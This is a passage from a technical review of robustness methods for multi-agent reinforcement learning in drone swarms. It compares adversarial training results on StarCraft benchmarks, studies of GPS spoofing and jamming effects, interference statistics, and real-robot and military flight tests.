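| Plain QMIX | 97% | 72% | 74% | 68% | 40% | 6% |
| Random observation noise | 97% | 80% | 87% | 73% | 55% | 5% |
| Random actions | 97% | 78% | 79% | 81% | 60% | 5% |
| FGSM | 97% | 84% | 97% | 71% | 61% | 9% |
| ATLA | 97% | 81% | 91% | 68% | 63% | 11% |
| ERNIE | 97% | 81% | 85% | 72% | 55% | 7% |
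| ROMANCE | 98% | 83% | 84% | 89% | 64% | 14% |
| WALL | 98% | 85% | 89% | 92% | 92% | 14% |
| IBAL | 99% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 86% | 86% |

Policies trained against FGSM won 97% of battles under that attack but only 9% under IBAL's. WALL's win rate fell from 92% under Wolfpack to 14% under IBAL's attack. On the map with three marines on each side, WALL won 83.3% of battles under Wolfpack and none under IBAL's attack. Nominal win rates were all between 97% and 99%, so they did not predict these drops.

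IBAL has an advantage in the last column because it is the only method that trained against that attack. The attack is also much harsher than Wolfpack, because it can keep the two groups hidden from each other for the whole battle, while Wolfpack lasts four or eight steps. In the other columns, IBAL's lead is smaller or absent. FGSM training did better than IBAL against FGSM, and WALL did better than IBAL against Wolfpack on four of the six maps.

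### Disabled and weakened units

Lee and colleagues also disabled one or two randomly chosen units, which then stood still. None of the nine methods was trained specifically for this, so it tests generalization better than IBAL's own attack does.

| Battle | Units disabled | Plain QMIX | Best method other than IBAL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 1 | 0% | 3.1% (ERNIE) | 25.0% |
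| 3 Stalkers against 3 Zealots | 1 | 5.2% | 55.4% (ROMANCE) | 93.5% |
| 5 mixed units against 5 | 1 | 0% | 8.3% (ROMANCE) | 81.7% |
| 8 marines against 8 | 1 | 13.3% | 25.4% (WALL) | 87.0% |
| 9 mixed units against 9 | 1 | 80.8% | 87.6% (ERNIE) | 99.0% |
| 9 mixed units against 9 | 2 | 35.4% | 50.0% (WALL) | 71.0% |
| 10 mixed units against 10 | 1 | 51.0% | 81.2% (random actions) | 92.7% |
| 10 mixed units against 10 | 2 | 1.0% | 27.1% (WALL) | 58.1% |

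On the four smaller maps, no method could cope with two disabled units. The gains elsewhere were large, especially in the battles with five and eight units. After the team in the eight-marine battle lost a member, damaged marines fell back, a healthier one held the front, and the survivors concentrated their fire on one target.

Lee and colleagues chose IBAL's settings partly by testing different values with one unit disabled on the maps with five and eight units. Two of the three largest gains are on those same maps, so the results are not fully independent of the tuning. IBAL's advantage on the other maps suggests that tuning does not explain the whole improvement, but a fair estimate would require testing on a kind of failure that was not used to choose the settings.

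Performance dropped suddenly when the units started with 20% less health. IBAL's three marines won 76.0% of battles with 10% less health, 83.8% with 15% less, and 1.7% with 20% less. Its eight marines won 92.3%, 89.8% and 20.0%. The game's damage rules probably explain the drop. A marine normally has 45 health points and loses 6 per hit from another marine, so it dies on the eighth hit. With 10% or 15% less health it dies on the seventh, and with 20% less on the sixth. Training helped the team when its marines died one hit sooner, but hardly helped when they died two hits sooner.

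### Less protection in a less predictable game

IBAL's results depend on the test world. On SMACv2, the version of the benchmark with random starting positions and unit types, IBAL had the highest nominal win rate in all three scenarios, from 51.6% to 78.1%. Under its own attack, it kept only 62% to 65% of that performance, compared with about 87% on the original maps. Plain QMIX did far worse under the attack, winning 5.4% to 11.3% of battles.

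Policies can do well on many of the original SMAC maps without seeing anything, so losing sight of half the team may matter less there. A drone swarm searching unfamiliar ground is probably closer to SMACv2, where policies need their observations, so the lower figures are the better guide.

Lee and colleagues also applied IBAL to MAPPO on three of the original maps. The resulting teams won at least 95% of battles under IBAL's attack, so the method does not depend on how QMIX estimates values.

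### What robustness costs

Worst-case training can lower performance in undisturbed conditions. In the Wolfpack experiments, RARL and RAP won 92.5% and 94.7% of undisturbed battles, compared with 98.7% for plain QMIX. These averages don't show whether all training runs did slightly worse or a few did much worse. On the map with nine mixed units, RARL averaged 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 33.7 points over five seeds. Four runs that won about 99% and one that won about 24% would produce these numbers. If so, the low average on this map came from one failed training run, which an engineer could discard.

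The IBAL comparison showed no loss of performance in battles without attacks, but plain QMIX already won 97% of those battles, which left little room to see a gain. The loss can be much larger in other settings, as in Peng and colleagues' retraining against adversarial bystanders. Mguni and colleagues warn that constant attack during training can also make a team too cautious.

Worst-case training also takes longer. For 10 million steps on a single graphics card, plain QMIX took 47 hours on average, ERNIE 51, FGSM 55 and IBAL 56. ROMANCE and WALL each took about 100 hours, and ATLA 106. Much of the extra time goes into training attackers or running a prediction network. This doesn't slow the finished policy, because the drones don't run the attacker.

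Training also suffers when the attacker is too strong. In the eight-marine battle, WALL became most robust when the Wolfpack attack targeted three helpers, and learning deteriorated with four. Attacks that were too frequent or too long also hurt training. IBAL never puts more than half the team in the small group, and on the map with five mixed units it worked best when that group was limited to one unit. This is probably because a team that loses whatever it does learns little about which actions are better. In practice, D therefore contains only disturbances that the team can still learn to survive, which may exclude severe jamming or the loss of half a swarm.

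### Whether robustness carries over to other disturbances

Lee and colleagues reported in 2025 that WALL was robust to a wide range of attacks, but it was not robust to IBAL's attack a year later. The IBAL results may not hold up any better, because the learned attackers in these tests came from separate training runs and had not been trained against the finished policies they faced. KataGo's defences also looked strong until researchers trained new attackers against them.

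Independent tests would help researchers check a defence against disturbances that its designers did not choose. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 study mentioned earlier, proposed one such set, which disturbs observations, actions and rewards separately. Li and colleagues' 13 disturbances are another, newer and larger set. Neither set was made for radio links.

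Some of the attacks resemble real failures more closely than others:

| Disturbance in the simulator | Nearest equivalent in a drone swarm | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or FGSM changes to observations | Small sensor errors | Real errors rarely point in the most harmful direction |
| Forced actions, as in EGA and Wolfpack | Hijacked flight software | The attacker also knows the complete state |
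| Hiding one group from the other | A swarm that jamming has split in two | The groups are random and have nothing to do with location |
| A disabled unit | A drone that hovers or has landed | Teammates can still see it |

The attack that hides one group from the other is the most relevant to jamming. If a drone knows its teammates' positions only from their messages, losing those messages could leave the same zeros in its inputs. In this attack, several links also fail together and stay down, unlike in tests that delete each message independently. None of the attacks moves a drone's estimated position steadily away from the true one, as spoofing can.

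It is unclear how much of IBAL's robustness depends on training against a worst-case attacker. The main comparison used mild random training, which either added noise to one unit's observations per step or gave one unit a random action in 30% of steps. IBAL hid large parts of the team, so its advantage may come more from the kind and severity of the disturbance than from the search for the worst one.

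Lee and colleagues tested this in part. A version of IBAL that blanked the same number of inputs at random made the team more robust in the eight-marine battle, but less so than the full method. In another test, they added random noise to the selected inputs instead of setting them to zero. The team won 78.1% of eight-marine battles, compared with 88.4% for standard IBAL. They describe the noise test as having one unit disabled, but standard IBAL's scores match its results under its own attack.

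A simpler alternative would be to blank all the inputs about a randomly chosen group of teammates. Lee and colleagues show that the inputs with the most mutual information largely describe the other group. The designer of a drone swarm already knows which inputs those are, because each teammate has its own slot in the input list. This training would not require estimating mutual information, and comparing it with IBAL at equal severity would show how much the search adds.

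## Tests of satellite navigation interference

The attacks used in worst-case training hide or distort some of a drone's inputs. Interference with satellite navigation can give a drone a wrong position estimate for a whole flight, and the drone reports that estimate to its teammates.

### From the receiver to the rest of the swarm

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground, which makes them easy to jam or spoof. A drone also has inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation. The autopilot, the software that keeps the drone flying, usually combines the two sources in an extended Kalman filter. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, describe how this works in PX4, a widely used autopilot:

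1. The filter predicts the drone's position from its last estimate and the drone's motion.
2. It compares the prediction with the position from the receiver.
3. If the two are close enough, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the receiver's position.
4. If they are too far apart, it ignores the receiver. If this continues, it treats the receiver as faulty or spoofed.

The new estimate is p + K(z − p), where p is the predicted position, z is the receiver's position, and K is the weight given to the receiver, between 0 and 1. If K is 0.2 and the receiver reports a point one metre east of the prediction, the estimate moves 20 centimetres east.

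Jamming removes the satellite measurement z, so the filter has only its own predictions. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. For b = 0.02 metres per second squared, that is 1 metre after ten seconds, 36 metres after a minute and 900 metres after five minutes. The autopilot detects the loss of satellite signals, though, and can switch to a fallback such as hovering or landing.

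Spoofing replaces z with a false value. The check in step 4 rejects a sudden jump but may accept a gradual change, because each false position that the filter accepts also shifts its next prediction. The autopilot then treats a wrong position as reliable, and nothing triggers a switch to a fallback.

A learned policy normally receives the goal's position relative to the drone. If the filter estimates the drone's position 10 metres too far east, the goal seems 10 metres farther west than it is, and a drone that follows this input perfectly arrives 10 metres west of the goal. The effect on the team depends on which drones have an error.

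| Drones with a position error | Calculated distances between drones | Calculated direction to the goal | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Wrong between that drone and its teammates | Wrong for that drone | Spoofing of one receiver |
| All, by the same amount | Correct | Wrong for all | A disturbance in the upper atmosphere |
| All, by different amounts | Wrong throughout the swarm | Wrong for all | Jamming, followed by inertial drift |

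When a single spoofing transmitter reaches several drones, every receiver that accepts its signals calculates almost the same position, wherever the receiver really is. The drones therefore have different position errors, and drones 50 metres apart would seem to be in almost the same place.

### An obstacle-avoidance policy misled by position

Jung and colleagues at Korea University tested a learned policy on a single simulated drone that flies to a goal without a map of the obstacles in its way. Ten times a second, the policy receives the distance and direction to the goal and a depth image, in which each pixel gives the distance to a surface. One part of the network reduces the image to a short list of features. The next part converts these features and the goal's distance and direction into a speed and a turn.

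A false position can make a drone fly into a wall that its camera shows clearly, because the right response to an obstacle depends on where the goal is. If the goal is in front of the wall, the drone should keep flying towards the wall, and if the goal is behind it, the drone should turn. The depth image is the same in both cases, so the network's reaction to the wall has to depend on the goal's position.

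Jung and colleagues also argue that the goal's distance and direction have a large influence because they enter the network late and directly, but they did not measure it. Their design uses one network for both navigation and avoidance, so it has no separate rule that stops the drone whenever the depth image shows a surface close ahead. Such a rule would not depend on position.

| | No error checks | Position changes limited by the autopilot's checks |
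|---|---|---|
| Possible false positions | Any, at any moment | Only gradual changes |
| What the attacker must know | The network, the drone's true position and its camera view | The drone's true position |
| Result | Collision | Collision, with the goal behind the obstacle and with the goal to one side |

Without interference, the drone reached the goal. The checks prevented the attacker from choosing the drone's action at will, but they did not prevent a collision. They may still make collisions rarer, but the paper shows example flights instead of collision rates, so it gives no estimate of how much the checks help.

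Jung and colleagues never ran the policy together with the PX4 autopilot's filter. They measured how far false signals could shift the filter's estimate in one simulator, then applied that limit to the policy's inputs in another. Their paper gives two values for the limit that differ by a factor of ten, although the smaller one fits the drift they observed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the policy than of one in the complete drone.

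### Curriculum training under spoofing

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) describes a policy trained to cope with false positions. The policy controls one simulated drone that has to reach a goal while avoiding other aircraft, a task called deconfliction. The other aircraft broadcast their positions, and the drone subtracts its own position from theirs. An error in its own position therefore distorts its calculated distance to the goal and to every other aircraft.

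The training never includes spoofing. It starts from a policy that has already trained against an adversary that interferes with its actions, and then continues in stages:

1. The simulator changes the drone's observations in the direction that harms the policy most.
2. The algorithm adjusts the critic so that its errors stay similar to those of the previous stage.
3. The simulator allows larger changes to the observations, and the process repeats.

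The errors in the second step are temporal-difference (TD) errors. A TD error is the gap between the critic's estimate for one step and the reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next. To compare two stages, the algorithm sorts both sets of errors and averages the differences between matching entries. If the errors are 1, 2 and 6 at one stage and 2, 3 and 10 at the next, the distance is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

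Very different attacks may disturb the critic in similar ways, so a policy prepared for one could also cope with another. Panda and colleagues prove that the loss under a new attack is limited if that attack keeps the TD errors close to those of the final training stage. Engineers cannot check this condition for an attack nobody has seen yet.

In the first test, the drone's measured position was off by a constant amount throughout the mission. The curriculum policy reached the goal in about 99% to 100% of missions, depending on the amount of other traffic. The best of the other robust methods reached it in 20% to 24%. Training without any robustness method did better than several of the robust methods, another case in which preparing for one disturbance did not help with a different one.

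A mission counted as a success if the drone arrived within 500 steps, so these percentages measure navigation, not safety. In most failed missions, the drone took an inefficient route and ran out of time.

In the second test, the false position made nearby obstacles seem farther away than they were. Most policies still reached the goal, and the curriculum policy's median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best robust alternative. The curriculum policy also had the smallest gap between the apparent and true distance to the nearest obstacle, which Panda and colleagues interpret as a more accurate picture of the risk. However, the policy does not correct its position, and this attack acts only near obstacles, so a route that kept farther away from them would also reduce the gap.

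Panda and colleagues seem to have chosen the final policy from three candidates partly by comparing the candidates' conflicts with other aircraft under spoofing. The designers were therefore already partly familiar with the test conditions, although these were new to the policy. They have not yet tested independently trained seeds. The results are promising for a single drone, but the other aircraft followed fixed paths, whereas teammates in a swarm would react to the drone's errors.

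### One drone's false position and another drone's collision

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones to study how teammates react when only one drone has a false position. The error is small enough for many detectors to mistake it for normal receiver error.

Both controllers in the study are rule-based, and Yao and colleagues name them after the researchers Vicsek and Olfati-Saber. Each adds up desired movements towards the destination, away from obstacles and close neighbours, and towards neighbours that are too far away.

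In one example with the Vicsek controller, drone 5 is about to pass an obstacle on the right. Drone 4's false position makes the two drones appear farther apart, so the controller pulls drone 5 towards drone 4 to keep the formation together. This pull is stronger than the push away from the obstacle, and drone 5 crashes into it. Drone 4 flies on undamaged, which makes the cause hard to trace.

The Olfati-Saber controller gives avoidance priority over formation, but it fails in other ways. A drone hemmed in by its neighbours may stop in front of an obstacle and be hit by another drone. Two drones may also collide when their paths around an obstacle cross.

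Yao and colleagues built two search tools, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary. Both rerun a mission with different position errors until another drone crashes or stops making progress, or the search ends without a failure. The researchers tested 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and position error size. The table gives the share of missions in which each tool found a failure, averaged over the two error sizes.

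| Controller and tool | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzGraph | 35% | 48% | 64% | 48.8% |
| Vicsek, SwarmFuzzBinary | 39% | 54% | 89% | 60.2% |
| Olfati-Saber, SwarmFuzzBinary | 68% | 93% | 99% | 86.5% |

These figures measure how often a harmful error exists for an attacker who knows the controller, the route and the obstacle locations, not how often drones crash. No drone collided in any mission without interference. Choosing the drone and timing at random caused failures in 8% of the five-drone missions with the larger error, compared with 49% for SwarmFuzzGraph, so accidental errors of the same size are much less dangerous than deliberately chosen ones.

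SwarmFuzzGraph found no failures with the Olfati-Saber controller, while SwarmFuzzBinary found them in most missions. A controller may therefore pass a search only because the search was poor. The same applies to tests that use opponents trained to exploit a learned policy.

Larger swarms failed more often, but they started in an area the same size as the smaller swarms did, so their drones were closer together. Wider spacing might reduce the effect. The simulations had no wind or sensor noise, and the obstacles were always in the same places.

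More interference does not always do more harm. A drone pushed moderately off course may hit an obstacle. With a smaller push it may still pass on the original side, and with a larger one it may pass safely on the other side. Testing only at the highest severity could therefore miss crashes that occur at lower levels.

Defences against false messages do not solve this problem. Drone 4's message is genuine, and it sends the same position to everyone, so the swarm already agrees on the false value. Only drone 4 estimates its own position, so honest teammates cannot outvote it and can check its report only by measuring that position themselves.

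### Whether learning makes the problem worse

The Vicsek and Olfati-Saber controllers, which are not learned, also fail because of this weakness. Like the network in Jung and colleagues' study, both combine competing goals into one movement, and a false position changes the balance between those goals.

An engineer can see how a rule-based controller balances formation against avoidance. In the Vicsek controller, the weight on formation can exceed the weight on avoidance, and an engineer can change either one. A neural network has no single weight for avoidance, but engineers can include false positions in its training so that it learns a balance suited to them. Yao and colleagues recommend that engineers also account for sensor errors when they tune rule-based controllers.

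*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a learned team. Its simulated delivery drones fly along routes that cross and merge, and all use the same learned policy to keep apart by changing speed. Each drone broadcasts the position it gets from satellite navigation, so everything a drone knows about the traffic can be wrong at once. Even without an attacker, signal reflections between tall buildings cause errors of 10 to 60 metres.

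During training, the simulator replaces a drone's observation with a harmful one with probability R. Searching for the worst observation at every step would be slow, so Zongo and colleagues derived an approximation:

worst observation ≈ true observation − κ · sign(∇V).

This is an FGSM attack on V, the critic's estimate. κ is the largest error allowed for each number in the observation. As in ERNIE, the training also penalizes the policy if the attack changes its action probabilities a lot. With this penalty, the loss of performance grows at most in proportion to R.

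Zongo and colleagues report collision rates near zero with up to 35% corruption, lower than those of a learned policy trained without corruption. Their model corrupts each step independently, so at 35% the chance that ten consecutive steps are all corrupted is about 1 in 36,000. A spoofed receiver, by contrast, can stay wrong for minutes. If the tests used the same model, the drones had true positions most of the time.

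Robust training therefore improved a learned policy, but the comparison was with another learned policy, so it does not show whether hand-written rules would have done better or worse. SwarmFuzzBinary uses no special knowledge of the controller it tests, so it could search for failures in a learned policy and a rule-based controller on the same missions. That would compare the two much more directly.

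### Interference outside the simulator

In October 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's Victoria Harbour. South China Morning Post's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* attributes the loss to jamming of GPS, the US satellite navigation system, and puts the damage at HK$1 million or more. Officials said an initial police investigation had ruled out hacking, according to South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*.

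The show drones followed a choreographed programme, so the incident is not evidence about learned policies. But it shows that interference can disable nearly half a fleet in one evening, whereas most simulation studies of drone losses remove one drone at a time. A fleet can also lose reliable position data without an adversary. Au and Lo report in *Hong Kong lawmakers call for contingency plans for drone shows* that organisers cancelled two National Day shows because of disturbances in the upper atmosphere, caused mainly by solar storms.

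Aviation bodies have the best official figures on how common interference is. Latvia's air navigation provider recorded 26 cases in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). It recorded 379 from January to April 2026, 5% fewer than in the same months of 2025 but far above the level before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

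Other counts are much larger. TRT World's *Russian GPS jamming disrupted 123,000 flights over Baltic airspace* cites a report by governments in the region to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Interference affected nearly 123,000 flights over the Baltic in the first four months of 2025. In April, it affected 27.4% of flights. ICAO counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*.

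These figures cannot be combined into one trend, because some are counts of flights and others are counts of events. The Baltic figure averages about 1,000 affected flights a day. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) cites a researcher's unofficial estimate of about 900 a day, apparently for all regions. The difference is probably due more to definitions than to any decline in interference.

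Hunt reports that one false position in an airliner can trigger warnings to climb when the aircraft is at a safe altitude, shift its place on the cockpit map by miles, and disrupt clocks and weather radar. An error can spread through a swarm in a similar way. Latvia's civil aviation agency says flights remain safe because aircraft have several navigation systems, but a small drone has less room for backups. Small drones also fly much lower than airliners, where hills and buildings may block interference from the ground, so the aviation figures do not show how often a swarm would encounter it.

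### Navigation without satellites

Several methods can replace a satellite position or check it, and drones in Ukraine already use some of them in combat.

| Method | What it does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Visual odometry | Measures movement from one camera image to the next | Small errors add up, and fog, darkness or featureless ground can stop it |
| Image matching | Compares camera images with a stored map | Over water or snow, in darkness, or where the landscape has changed |
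| Terrain matching | Compares the height of the ground below with an elevation map | Over water and flat ground |
| Ranging between drones | Measures the distances between teammates | It gives the swarm's shape but not its place on the map, and jamming can block radio ranging |
| Authenticated signals | Confirm that navigation data came from a real satellite | They can still be jammed, and a delayed copy of a real signal may pass |

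None of the 2025 and 2026 studies described here tested a learned swarm policy with one of these replacements. They do show that carrying a camera is not enough. The drone in Jung and colleagues' study used its camera only to avoid obstacles and took its position from satellites. The autopilot could have detected the error by comparing the camera images with the reported movement. Yao and colleagues also recommend checking satellite positions against other sensors.

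A replacement for satellite navigation can also cause a distribution shift. Satellite errors usually stay within a few metres, while visual odometry errors grow with the distance flown. If each drone's position estimate drifts by 1% of that distance, it is wrong by 50 metres after five kilometres. If two drones drift in unrelated directions, their estimated relative position is typically wrong by about 70 metres. Training with satellite accuracy would not have included errors this large in teammates' positions.

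Ranging, which measures the distances between drones directly, can reveal drones that report false positions. *Detection and Mitigation of Position Spoofing Attacks on Cooperative UAV Swarm Formations* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes software that checks whether any arrangement of the swarm fits both the reported positions and the measured distances. If none does, at least one drone must be misreporting, and the software checks smaller groups to identify which. In simulations, this raised the detection rate by up to 65% over earlier methods when the false reports were independent, and by up to 55% when several drones colluded.

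These results predate 2025, and the method has three limits. Colluding drones can make an honest teammate appear to be at fault. The check also has to tolerate measurement errors, and the tolerance in Bi and colleagues' formulation is wide, so it might miss errors as small as those that caused collisions in Yao and colleagues' missions. And if all the drones have the same position error, the distances between them still match, so the check can't detect that the whole swarm is in the wrong place.

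A receiver that requires signals to be authenticated can reject forged navigation data. Panda and colleagues assume that civilian signals lack authentication, although Europe's Galileo system now offers it for its open signal. Under jamming, the receiver has no signal to authenticate, so the drone still needs another source of position.

Combining methods would cover more of these gaps. Suppose three of five drones, not in a straight line, can find their positions by matching images to a map, but the other two are over water and can't. If every drone knows its altitude, the distances to the first three are enough to locate the other two. But if one of the three matches the wrong place on the map, the positions calculated for the drones over water will also be wrong.

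## Flight tests and military trials

Nearly all the evidence on how disturbances affect learned teams comes from simulators, including the HG-STR results. *Learning To Communicate Over An Unknown Shared Network* (2025) notes that most studies of communicating agents are limited to simulators or specific tasks. Researchers have flown real drones with learned policies, but usually only three to six at a time. Some of these flights test difficulties unrelated to radio, such as the changing surroundings in *Learning safe and decentralized flight for aerial swarms* (2026).

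A search of the preprint server arXiv for hardware tests of teams running learned policies under message loss or delay since 2025 found none under live jamming. The search may have missed one, and it did not cover military trials held in 2026.

Even flights described as decentralized often depend on equipment that the drones don't carry. Many use motion capture, in which cameras around the flight area track markers on each drone and supply its position. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025), three real drones each had their own policy, but all the policies ran on one laptop, which sent commands ten times a second.

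### Five ground robots on a real radio network

*A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed measurement of how a real communication network affects robots running a learned policy, though it used ground robots. Five robots drove through a narrow passage and regrouped on the other side. Each robot knew only its own position and goal, and learned about the others from messages in a format developed during training. Each robot's neural network added up the messages from all its neighbours, so a lost message had the same effect as a neighbour being out of range.

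Blumenkamp and colleagues moved from the simulator to the full system in stages, with 192 runs per stage. A run succeeded if all five robots reached their goals without a collision.

| Stage | Success rate | Median time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Real robots, one computer decides for all at once | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Same computer, but the five policies run out of step | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
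| Policies on the robots, messages sent through a router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| Policies on the robots, messages sent directly by radio | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

With direct radio, the success rate was 25.5 percentage points lower than in the simulator. About 16 of those points were lost when the policies moved onto the robots and had to use a real network. The robots' small computers may have contributed, but Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute the loss to communication delays. In another simulation, longer delays caused many more failures but had much less effect on the speed of successful runs, which suggests that outdated information mainly caused collisions.

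No one was jamming these robots, but messages could still be lost. In a separate test of the direct network, about 84% of messages arrived within 20 milliseconds and the rest were lost because the transmitters were competing for the same channel. If losses were independent, a robot would receive all four of its teammates' messages in only half of the steps. With the software's default settings and heavier traffic, only 44% of messages arrived. The perfect links that many simulation studies assume may therefore be unrealistic even in a room with no jamming.

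The robots also could not relay messages for one another, as those in Jiang's simulated swarm could. Position data still came from motion capture over a separate wireless network, which a jammer could also have disrupted.

### Newer tests with late or missing messages

Training with delays seems to help on real hardware. In *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), ground vehicles trained with delayed messages had no collisions on a three-lane test road, regardless of the number of obstacles. Vehicles trained with varying delays finished sooner than those trained with a fixed delay. Vehicles without communication were slower and sometimes collided. Late messages were therefore more useful than none in this task, although the comparison does not separate the effect of the messages from the effect of training with delays.

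Researchers often test message loss separately from real drone flights. *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that carry a load together. In simulation, the safety rate of five-drone teams fell from 76.2% to 72.4% when 2% of messages were lost, and to 61.4% when 5% were lost. The real flights, which used three drones and a central computer that estimated their positions, succeeded in all ten test scenarios. These flights do not show whether message loss would reduce safety in the air as it did in simulation.

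*LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to field conditions, with six palm-sized drones that flew indoors and outdoors and did all sensing and computing on board. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity 50 times a second and used the data from its two nearest neighbours. The test of less frequent messages was again in simulation, where the success rate stayed above 95% on a straight course and above 85% when drones had to cross paths.

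These percentages probably count individual drones. At the normal message rate, 84.3% of drones in teams of eight completed the crossing task, but only 48% of the teams got every drone to its goal without a collision. Low speed also made old messages less harmful. At half a metre per second, roughly the average in the simulations, a position that is half a second old is wrong by only 25 centimetres.

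### Six drones that exchange no messages

A swarm can avoid the problem of lost messages by not sending any. In *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained drones that see one another with depth cameras and treat teammates as moving obstacles. In the main test, described in their preprint *Back to Newton's Laws* (2024), three drones started on each side of a gate too narrow for all six to pass at once, and the two groups had to swap sides.

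The training is not trial and error in the usual sense. The simulator uses equations simple enough for the algorithm to calculate directly how a small change to each weight in the network would affect the result:

1. The simulator flies the drones for ten seconds among random obstacles.
2. A loss function adds penalties for flying at the wrong velocity, approaching obstacles and moving jerkily.
3. The algorithm traces each penalty back through the equations of motion to the network's earlier decisions. It shrinks the traced effect by a factor of e^(−0.92t) over t seconds, which leaves 40% after one second and 6% after three.
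4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

The shrinking factor keeps the calculation stable and stops the algorithm from penalizing a drone for not avoiding an obstacle it could not yet detect.

All six real drones passed through the gate and reached their goals. Some waited, followed another drone or backed away to let one through, although no part of the loss function rewards cooperation. The drones may have learned to wait because the obstacle penalty is multiplied by the speed of approach, which makes it close to zero for a drone that hovers or retreats.

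The 90% success rate in the abstract is for single drones, not the swarm. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that their swarm did about as well in simulation as Ego-v2, a planner that relies on communication. In the gate test, motion capture provided each drone's velocity and the direction of its goal, so the drones did not navigate entirely by themselves.

In a separate test of single drones, those without any velocity input flew as reliably as those with motion capture, while those that relied on visual odometry crashed more often, especially at high speed. This is relevant to false positions because a wrong estimate was worse than none. Leaving out an input that is often wrong can therefore make a policy more robust, if the drone can do its task without it.

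### A lost drone and a shared load

The best physical evidence on drone losses comes from *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, 2025), in which three drones carry a 1.4-kilogram load on cables. Each drone observes its own state, the load and the load's target position, but not its teammates. The load's motion gives the drones the information they need about each other, so if one pulls too hard, the load moves and the others respond.

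Zeng and colleagues gave one drone a different controller that pulled the load away from its target and then pushed it towards the other drones. In another test, they switched a drone off in flight. The table compares the errors in the load's position and angle with those of a policy that observes every drone.

| Disturbance | Policy that does not observe teammates | Policy that observes teammates |
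|---|---|---|
| One drone pulls and pushes the load | 0.28 m, 8.9° | 0.42 m, 30.1° |
| One drone fails, then the target changes | 0.67 m, 50.3° | 1.50 m, 73.4° |

After the failure, the dead drone hung below the load. The two remaining drones could no longer control the load's rotation around one axis, but they could still turn it and move it. The policy that observed teammates began to oscillate, probably because the failed drone gave it inputs outside its training range. Simulated teams with inputs for dead teammates had a similar problem.

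The policy that observed teammates may have flown only in simulation, which Zeng and colleagues used to test other alternatives safely. They show example flights rather than success rates. The drones exchanged no messages, but a motion capture system sent each one the load's position 100 times a second. Outdoors, the drones would need to measure that position with their own cameras.

### What a swarm gives up without messages

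If drones don't exchange messages, an attacker can't jam the links between them or insert false messages. How much the swarm loses by not communicating depends on whether each drone can see what it needs. The drones at the gate could see the gate and their nearby teammates, and the drones with the load could all see the load.

In the five-drone search, drone 3 cannot see whether drone 2 is covering the southern sector several hundred metres away, or learn that drone 2 has found the vehicle. The drones could follow sectors assigned before take-off, but they could not reassign a sector after a loss or send a second drone to confirm a sighting. Teams like the one in HearSee would fail outright, because each member needs information that only the other can observe.

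Cameras also miss teammates hidden behind obstacles, and even good sensing does not guarantee coordination. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports flights in which groups of three and five drones exchanged no information and used a policy trained with three drones. In one tight layout, two drones touched in the central opening because the policy steered them towards each other.

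For many missions, a compromise may work better. The drones would use any messages they receive, but could still avoid one another and finish a simpler version of the task without them. Testing this would require flying the same team both with its links on and with them off.

### DARPA's flights without communications

The best-known military trials of drone teams with their links cut were part of Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). CODE's software was not a learned swarm policy. In February 2019, six CODE-equipped aircraft flew at a test range in Arizona. DARPA (2019) reports that they carried out their objectives even when communications were offline and satellite navigation was unavailable. There were four demonstration runs, and up to 14 virtual aircraft took part alongside the real ones, according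 to I-Connect007's *In the Sky and on the Ground, Collaboration Vital to DARPA's CODE*.

"Communications offline" may have meant only that the drones had lost contact with their operator. In UPI's account of the 2018 tests, a commander directed the drones until communications were "deemed degraded or cut off", after which they continued without human direction and communicated among themselves. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) also says that the aircraft shared information efficiently. The 2018 flights therefore mainly tested the loss of the operator's link, whereas the simulation studies cut the links between teammates. It is also unclear from UPI's wording whether anyone jammed the operator's link or the organisers simply declared it lost.

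### Drones that failed in Alaska

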